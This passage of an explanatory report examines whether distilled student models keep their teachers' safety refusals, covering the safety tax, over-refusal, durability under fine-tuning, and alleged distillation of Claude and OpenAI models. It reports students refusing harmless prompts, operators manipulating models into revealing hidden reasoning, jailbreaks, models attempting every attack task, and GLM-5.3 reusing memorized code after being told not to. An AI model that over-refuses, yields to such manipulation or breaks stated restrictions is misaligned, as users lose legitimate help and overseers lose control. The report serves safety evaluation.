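The paper reports that the refusal rate for all seven models rose by 18.39 percent. Its averages rose from 60.54 percent to 68.93 percent, a difference of 8.39 points, so 18.39 is probably a misprint.

After retraining, the students also refused more than the instruct models of the same families, whose refusal rate averaged 60.65 percent. But largely the same group wrote the benchmark and the training data, and both cover subjects such as discrimination and infringement of rights, so the gain could be smaller on other kinds of request.

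The effect on reasoning varied, with changes ranging from −3.1 to +1.1 points on MATH-500 and from −1.8 to +5.0 on GPQA. LiveCodeBench scores fell in all seven models, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. They also fell in all five RealSafe-R1 students, so a small loss of coding skill is the most consistent decline in reasoning across these two projects. The China Unicom evaluation did not test for over-refusal, and the RealSafe-R1 results show how much safety training can increase it.

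### Rewarding safety and reasoning together

Reinforcement learning can discourage over-refusal directly, because a reward can distinguish a proper refusal from an unnecessary one. *CoSMo-RL* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tuned a model on teacher-written reasoning traces, then applied reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewarded only general ability. The second also rewarded safety and moral judgment, using a safety reward model that labels each response as safe, unsafe or an unnecessary refusal.

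The researchers report consistent gains from the method on several models, including one from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Their main model started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which takes images as well as text. Its safety score on MM-SafetyBench, a set of attacks that combine text and images, rose from 70.4 to 90.9 percent. It also accepted 99.2 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 91.2, and its GPQA Diamond score rose from 50.5 to 59.6.

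The model's IFEval score for following formatting instructions fell from 86.3 to 74.9. The paper calls this no significant drop, though its discussion section acknowledges a tension between safety and instruction following. The safety training may not have caused the drop, since the largest R1 student lost 13 points on the same test after distillation alone. Because the method adds reasoning and safety together, measuring how much the safety training lowers performance would require the same training without the safety rewards.

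Over-refusal also looks worse on MSSBench, where half the situations are safe and half unsafe. The model helped in 86.5 percent of the safe situations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 helped in 98 to 99 percent. It responded correctly to 55.3 percent of the unsafe ones. When Ding and colleagues removed a reward for helpfulness, these figures changed to 94.2 and 44.0 percent. When they also removed a reward for attention to the image, the figures were 69.8 and 71.0 percent. The average of the two scores stayed between 69 and 71 percent in all three versions, so the rewards mostly shifted the balance between caution and helpfulness and had little effect on how well the model distinguished safe situations from unsafe ones.

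### The dispute over a safety tax

Researchers call the cost of safety training a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance, which amounts to

$$\text{safety tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\bigr)$$

where *J* with subscript *r* is the model's reasoning score, *θ*₀ its weights before safety training and *θ* its weights afterwards. On this definition, the 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 student paid a tax of only about one point, even though it now refuses most harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Ding and colleagues count over-refusal as part of the tax. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to measure.

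The largest reported losses of reasoning come from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples for five passes, using two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with the same short piece of thinking and a refusal. The other dataset comes from SafeChain, a set of long safety traces that an earlier team generated with the 70-billion-parameter R1 student. The table gives accuracy on GPQA and the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that each model answered harmfully.

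| Model | GPQA: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| R1 student Qwen-32B | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 to 23 points. The average score of s1.1-32B across AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500 fell from 63.40 to 32.49, below the 40.76 that the original instruct model had scored before reasoning training.

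SafeChain lowered the same average by less, 7 points, but it also reduced harm less. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers who add safety after reasoning seem to face an unavoidable trade-off between the two. Their LIMO-32B result doesn't fit a trade-off, because the model lost 8 points on GPQA with SafeChain and became no safer. Poorly chosen safety data can apparently damage reasoning without improving safety.

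The R1 student lost only 1 point on GPQA with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that the traces did little damage because they came from a closely related model and resembled what the student already wrote. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues give the same reason for the small losses in their experiments. Their version of this student scored 61.45 on GPQA Diamond both before and after safety training, while its harm score on plain requests fell from 0.25 to zero. DirectRefusal lowered the same student's GPQA score by 15 points, so a loss that large looks avoidable.

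The training settings may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times that of RealSafe-R1 and repeated each example five times. Training so intensively on one fixed piece of thinking could damage a model's reasoning even if the text had nothing to do with safety. A control group trained on harmless questions with equally short, fixed thinking would show how much of the safety tax comes from the safety content and how much from the format. The length of the trace is a less likely cause, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety traces gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning.

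*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing remedies reduce the capability loss from safety training but still leave a slight one. That fits the small coding losses in RealSafe-R1 and the China Unicom models. For the R1 students, over-refusal looks like a bigger problem than lost reasoning, though fewer studies measure over-refusal.

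### A teacher with safety from pretraining

Even a successful repair may not last, because later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals again. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation could make refusals more durable. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a version of the small open model SmolLM2-1.7B. Its developers had built safety into the pretraining text by rewriting moderately unsafe web pages with safer wording and more context, and by turning the most unsafe pages into refusal dialogues and educational articles.

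The experiment had four steps:

1. Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM with the ordinary SmolLM2 after both had received the same safety post-training, which teaches a finished base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both were safe at first. After one pass of fine-tuning on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, SafeLM answered 0.80 percent of harmful requests and SmolLM2 answered 14.16 percent.
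2. They distilled SafeLM into an ordinary SmolLM2 base model. The student wrote two responses to each prompt from the safety pretraining data, and the teacher scored them token by token.
3. They trained control students that differed in one respect. One had a teacher whose safety came only from post-training. The other learned from text that SafeLM had written.
4. They fine-tuned every student on GSM8K and tested it again.

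The students also trained on ordinary instruction data, to preserve their general ability. The combined objective was

$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{on-policy}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where the first term compares the student with the teacher on the student's own responses and the second is ordinary fine-tuning on the instruction data. That data included two sets of safety examples, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests answered on four benchmarks, and average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

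| Model | Who writes the text | Harmful answers: before GSM8K | After GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after post-training | – | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.42 |
| SmolLM2, post-training only | – | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.00 |
| Student of post-trained teacher | Student | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.12 |
| Student of SafeLM | Teacher | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.51 |
| Student of SafeLM | Student | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.20 |

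Safety became more durable only when the student trained on its own text with SafeLM's scores. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, that student closed about two thirds of the gap in harmful answers between ordinary post-training and SafeLM. Before this fine-tuning, every student answered fewer than 3 percent of harmful requests, so distillation improved durability much more than initial safety.

The student also avoided SafeLM's main weakness, its low general capability. The student scored 48.43 on MMLU, while SafeLM scored 26.56, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A teacher can therefore pass on refusals without being more capable than its student. But none of the general tests measured how often the student refused harmless requests, so some of the added safety could have come with over-refusal.

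Shang and colleagues show how the student's response to a request for tools that scrape email addresses changed during distillation. At first, the student listed some tools. After 250 training steps, it apologized but still offered information about popular tools. At step 500 it refused and mentioned consent, and at step 1,000 it refused plainly. This single example suggests that the student learned the opening of a refusal before it learned to withhold the information.

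On-policy distillation can correct mistakes like the half-learned refusal at step 250, because the teacher can penalize the offer of help that follows the apology. Shang and colleagues also found that this method lowered the probability of harmful words more than training on teacher-written text did. However, they show only five words, chosen because both the teacher and the successful student strongly suppressed them, so these examples probably exaggerate the typical effect.

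### Larger students from another family

The teacher's probabilities are harder to use when the teacher and student split text into different tokens. SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama splits it into "ammon" and "ium". Shang and colleagues grouped tokens that covered the same text before comparing probabilities. When they skipped this step with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, the student answered 23.58 percent of harmful requests after GSM8K training. The same Llama model with post-training alone answered 18.74 percent.

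With the grouping, that student answered 11.57 percent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student answered 11.86 percent, compared with 16.66 percent for post-training alone. The first student closed about 40 percent of the gap to SafeLM and the Llama student closed about 30 percent, both less than the SmolLM2 student did.

The result for the 8-billion-parameter student is uncertain because the average gives small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. The percentages are consistent with benchmarks of 320, 50, 100 and 520 requests. If every request is weighted equally, distillation lowered this student's rate of harmful answers only from 13.1 to 10.5 percent, which could be chance. By the same calculation, the 3-billion-parameter student's rate fell from 16.8 to 10.6 percent, which is well beyond sampling error.

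### Later training on harmful data

Safety that survives harmless fine-tuning may still be lost when someone deliberately tries to remove it. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the GSM8K data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on 500 other harmful questions. With no harmful training data, the distilled SmolLM2 student gave harmful answers 21.4 percent of the time, compared with 38.4 percent for the model with post-training alone. With 10 percent harmful data, the rates rose to 51.0 and 57.4 percent.

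When harmful examples made up 20 percent or more of the data, the two students performed about equally. SafeLM itself still gave harmful answers to only 23.2 percent of questions when the share was 20 percent, and to 40.8 percent when it was 40 percent. So SafeLM's student acquired some of its teacher's resistance to accidental damage but little of its resistance to an attacker with enough harmful examples.

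Shang and colleagues tried the same approach with hazardous knowledge. Their teacher had learned little dangerous biology because its developers had removed such material from its pretraining data. When the distilled student was then trained on GSM8K, its score on a version of WMDP's biology questions without answer options rose from 31.32 to 31.97 percent. The score of a model that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method that Lee and colleagues tested, rose from 28.07 to 36.25 percent.

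Lee and colleagues' student quickly recovered its Korean when they retrained it on Korean, even though it had learned from a clean teacher. Shang and colleagues retrained their student on school mathematics, which is a much easier test of whether it recovers biology than retraining it on biology would be.

### Why refusals from o1-mini failed

The o1-mini experiment made none of its three students safer, most likely because many of o1-mini's responses engaged closely with harmful material. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, kept only explicit refusals. Training on only o1-mini's simple refusals did make the Llama and Qwen students safer.

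The lack of reasoning traces is a weaker explanation. The o1-mini data contained only final answers, while RealSafe-R1's traces included the reasoning from a request to a refusal. But training on DirectRefusal's short, fixed refusals reduced harm more than training on SafeChain's long traces, and the students that Shang and colleagues trained weren't reasoning models. Traces in a familiar style may mainly help a reasoning model keep its other skills.

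Shang and colleagues' student models were all safe before further fine-tuning, whichever teacher they had. Their mix of training data probably helped. Each trained on ordinary instructions and established safety examples as well as the teacher's scores, while the o1-mini students trained only on responses to safety prompts.

Who wrote the safety training text seems to matter more for how long safety lasts. Shang and colleagues' student answered almost no harmful requests after training on teacher-written text, and it lost its advantage only after the mathematics training. RealSafe-R1 also used teacher-written text successfully, but its students had already learned R1's style. The o1-mini students were imitating an unfamiliar model, which may have disturbed their existing refusals more.

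The o1-mini students also started out safer, which may be why Gemma became less safe even when trained on simple refusals. The R1 students in the RealSafe-R1 experiment initially refused so few unsafe prompts that even imperfect refusal data could help them.

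## What laboratories report about copied and official small models

Adding a modest set of refusals to the training data can make a distilled student much safer, so its safety depends heavily on what its developer adds. When someone copies a closed model without permission, the copier decides whether to add anything. American AI companies argue that such copying spreads dangerous capabilities without the original model's protections. These companies can see the requests sent to their own services but not the training that follows, so they have much less evidence about how the copied models behave than about the copying itself.

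### What the companies saw and what they inferred

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | Anthropic's basis for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
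| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision and later reasoning traces | Metadata matching senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and a match with its product roadmap |

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check these detailed observations against Anthropic's logs. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the exchanges as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts".

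Anthropic's statement about safety is an inference, since its post reports no test of a copied model. Anthropic writes that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and later that they are "unlikely to retain" them. It also doesn't distinguish Claude's external safeguards, which a copy can't inherit, from trained refusals, which a copy can learn if the copied answers include them. Most of the exchanges concerned coding and tool use, so they plausibly contained few refusals.

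Anthropic also says that DeepSeek asked Claude for acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions, and thinks the purpose was to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using distillation to teach avoidance, and a developer copying a model could use the same method to train the copy not to help with weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum made a stronger claim on the same day, writing that models with distilled coding skills have learned "little, if any" of their source models' safety training. It offered no data either. The Forum contrasts such copying with authorized distillation, done within a company or under a permissive license. But permission doesn't directly affect what a student learns. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model, and several of the resulting students still answered many harmful requests.

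*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues mainly that copying helps China catch up with the United States. Its definition of adversarial distillation leaves out safety measures, and an endnote credits that part of the argument to the Forum. The paper therefore adds little independent support for the safety claim.

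CNAS tries to show how much the copiers gained. It cites an estimate that the exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It argues that even divided among the three developers, this exceeds R1's entire fine-tuning set of about 6.4 billion tokens "by orders of magnitude". An even division would give each developer 8 to 21 times as many tokens as the R1 set, but DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. If exchanges were equally long for all three developers, DeepSeek collected between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set.

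CNAS also acknowledges that nobody outside these companies can measure the effect directly. Measuring it would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. The same experiment would be needed to measure the copied data's effect on the model's refusals.

### The later accusations

In October 2026, Anthropic said that a fourth company, Beijing-based Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had tried to distill Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and it estimated that new defenses had cut the amount of reasoning text that distillers extracted by a factor of 10 to 100.

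The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes another of Anthropic's examples, in which queries to Moonshot's Kimi models were forwarded to Claude. One query, linked to China's military, asked for analysis of surveillance-camera footage. This is a different problem from distillation because Claude itself answers the forwarded queries, with whatever safeguards Anthropic applies. The incident therefore gives no evidence about the safety of a copied model.

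OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes attempts to extract hidden reasoning from its models, beginning in early July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models so that the models reproduced reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. They did not break encryption or get into a database.

In November, OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. OKdiario reports that OpenAI attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. OpenAI also tested its defenses with automated attacks designed by its own team. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to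 0.9 percent. These figures measure how well OpenAI protects its reasoning traces.

OpenAI argues that a copy might help with a cyberattack that the original model would have refused to assist or that its external protections would have blocked. It makes a similar argument about biology, where a model that assists research might also assist someone who wants to create a pathogen. Both concerns are reasonable, but press accounts of OpenAI's cyber-transfer study describe no test of refusals.

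### Anthropic's own test of GLM-5.3

The closest thing to a published safety test of an alleged copy is Anthropic's September test of GLM-5.3, which it ran before publicly accusing Z.ai of distilling Claude for that model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives some of the results. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 runs. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability, did so in 56.

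The version of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai released also refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. If GLM-5.3 is a distilled copy, this result contradicts the general claim that copies end up with little or no trained refusal.

Anthropic nevertheless called the safeguards weak, because fairly simple techniques could get around them and a modified version of the weights refused very little. This is a serious risk with a model that writes attacks so well. But anyone with a model's weights can try to remove its refusals, whether or not its developer distilled it from another model, so the ease of removing them doesn't show that distillation weakened the safeguards.

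The refusals GLM-5.3 did make could have come from Claude's outputs, Z.ai's own safety training or both. Z.ai did some safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls.

### Replies to the accusations

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October accusation. In the supplement to its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek addressed the suspicion that it had trained on OpenAI's outputs. It wrote that it had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI during the final phase of pretraining its base model. That statement predates Anthropic's accusation and doesn't cover Claude.

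Critics of the companies alleging copying have mostly questioned the companies' motives and consistency. The companies have a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and Anthropic's February post also cites it as a reason for export controls on chips. *Distilling the arguments down*, a commentary on AI and copyright, compares the companies' complaint to that of authors and publishers whose work AI companies used without permission to build competing products.

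Others doubt that there is a clear line between copying and normal practice, and Fortune (2026) raised the same question about Anthropic's accusations. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry standard and says that distilling from closed services has always been a grey area. It reports that the Olmo models, which its author works on at the American institute Ai2, were trained using a mix of open and closed teacher models, and that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open models. Toner calls the violation in the Chinese cases a breach of contract, but CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may also be a crime.

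These objections are good reasons to seek independent evidence, but they aren't directly relevant to whether the copies are safe. A company with a commercial motive may still be right about the risk, and a student model trained with permission from the teacher model's developer can be just as dangerous as one trained without it.

### Independent tests of the accused developers' models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI added a publicly available jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software.

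Other testers found a similar pattern. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 never refused its offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish running the hacking benchmark. In Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular reports that GLM-5.3 attempted all 13 of its simulated attacks and completed three at least once.

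UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

| Model | Tester | Plainly harmful requests | Technical attack tasks |
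|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Refused most | Refused none |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | – | Refused none |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Refused about as often as Anthropic's models | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | – | Refused none |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | – | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |

Differences in the type of request seem to explain much of the apparent conflict between these results. The GLM models refuse when the wording makes a harmful purpose obvious but comply when the same kind of work looks like an engineering task. The largest R1 student had a similar weakness on the Code Interpreter test. A refusal benchmark of only blunt questions would not detect this weakness.

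The comparison with American models also depends on external safeguards. For its refusal tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public receives them, including any filters for specific areas such as hacking or biology. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. This is a fair comparison of what users can get from each model, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the weights rather than the filters.

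None of these tests can show that distillation caused the weak refusals. Anthropic's accusation against Z.ai concerned GLM-5.3, so GLM-5.2 may not have learned from Claude. Anthropic accused Moonshot five months before Kimi K3 came out and did not say which models Moonshot had trained on the copied data. Even if the testers knew a model was a copy, they would need to compare it with a version trained with the same safety training but without the copied data.

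Some evidence suggests that the developer's choices matter. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, though many more than the American ones. It also appeared to resist hijacking attempts better than other open models did. These differences could reflect different safety training, but the developers' models and data differ in too many other ways to be sure.

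Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code in its tests too, though doing so doesn't always break a rule. The finding shows that a model can fail to follow restrictions even when refusals aren't involved, but it doesn't show where GLM-5.3 learned to do this.

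All of these tests were also run on large models, so they give little information about whether small student models keep a teacher's refusals. Running GLM-5.3 well takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Small models that developers distill themselves

Developers' own small models are a better comparison, because the same company controls both teacher and student and usually discloses some details of the training. Four well-known model families combined distillation and safety training in different ways.

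Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls its method for training the smaller models strong-to-weak distillation. The two main large models went through four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning on general tasks. The six smaller ones instead imitated text from a larger Qwen3 model and then went through on-policy distillation. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 85.7 for the largest. Alibaba describes no separate safety stage for the small models and gives no refusal scores for the small or large models.

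Google trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models to match a larger model's probabilities during pretraining. It then taught them to follow instructions, trained them to match a larger model again, this time on text they had written themselves, and applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety training therefore came after the first distillation and alongside the second.

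Meta made the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by pruning an 8-billion-parameter model, and used probabilities from larger Llama models as targets in pretraining. It then included safety training when it turned them into chat assistants. The 3-billion-parameter assistant scored 63.4 on MMLU, compared with 69.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant.

Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that already had safety training, on reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini. The training prompts covered science, mathematics and code, and included safety-focused tasks. Other developers made OpenThinker and s1.1 in a similar way, but without the safety examples.

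Outside researchers have measured refusals in several of these models, but only as baselines for other experiments. In a multilingual test by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B initially gave unsafe responses less than half as often as Llama-3-8B, which is at least as large as either model and which Meta had not distilled in this way.

The Qwen3 result is especially useful because that student began as a base model, as most of the R1 students did. Alibaba distilled from teachers that had finished post-training, whereas DeepSeek took its reasoning samples from an unfinished checkpoint. The low rate suggests that ordinary distillation from a finished assistant can transfer a good deal of refusal behavior. However, Alibaba doesn't say how many harmful requests its training prompts contained, and the Qwen3 base model may have learned to refuse some requests in pretraining.

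Budathoki and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemma models before any further training and found that the 2-billion-parameter model's harmful-response rate on SORRY-Bench was only about 4 points higher than the 9-billion-parameter model's. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smaller model trails by about 20 points. The smaller model is therefore much closer to the larger one in refusals than in general knowledge, the opposite of what we would expect from the warnings about copied models. The most likely reason is that Google trained the small model for safety directly.

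However, a model that scores well on safety at release may become less safe when a customer fine-tunes it. The small Gemma model became much less safe when Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained it on o1-mini's answers.

The most informative test of Phi-4-reasoning would compare its refusals with Phi-4's on the same prompts, as Zhao and colleagues did for OpenThinker and s1.1. If Phi-4-reasoning kept most of Phi-4's refusals, that would support including safety examples in the reasoning data from the start.

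### Testing a student before release

A developer can't use a teacher model's safety results to certify a student, even when both come from the same company. The student may start from a different checkpoint, be trained on only part of the teacher's behavior and run without the teacher's filters, so the developer has to test it directly.

Small models also need capability tests, because they can still be harmful. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3-Flash, the lighter version of Z.ai's model, could link several known software flaws into a working attack for about $20. A developer could miss this by testing only the large model for hacking skill and assuming the small one was much weaker.

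The refusal tests should include technical tasks as well as plainly harmful questions, since GLM-5.2 did well on the questions but refused none of the tasks. They should also include harmless requests, to catch the over-refusal that some of the RealSafe-R1 students developed. If a company plans to serve the student model with filters, it should report scores with and without them. If it plans to release the weights, the score without filters matters most, and the company should also measure how quickly refusals disappear under ordinary fine-tuning.

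This matters more when models are distilled in chains. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has copied a skill, others can distill it from that developer's open model. American companies also build on other developers' models, as NVIDIA did when it used Chinese teachers. Each developer in the chain chooses its own data and safety training, so tests of the first teacher become less relevant with each new student.

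Storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision could change what it refuses. CAISI tested a lower-precision version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to users. It first confirmed that this version could reproduce Z.ai's published scores in science and mathematics. A change in refusals might not show up in such scores, so a developer that compresses a student model for phones should repeat its refusal tests on the compressed version.
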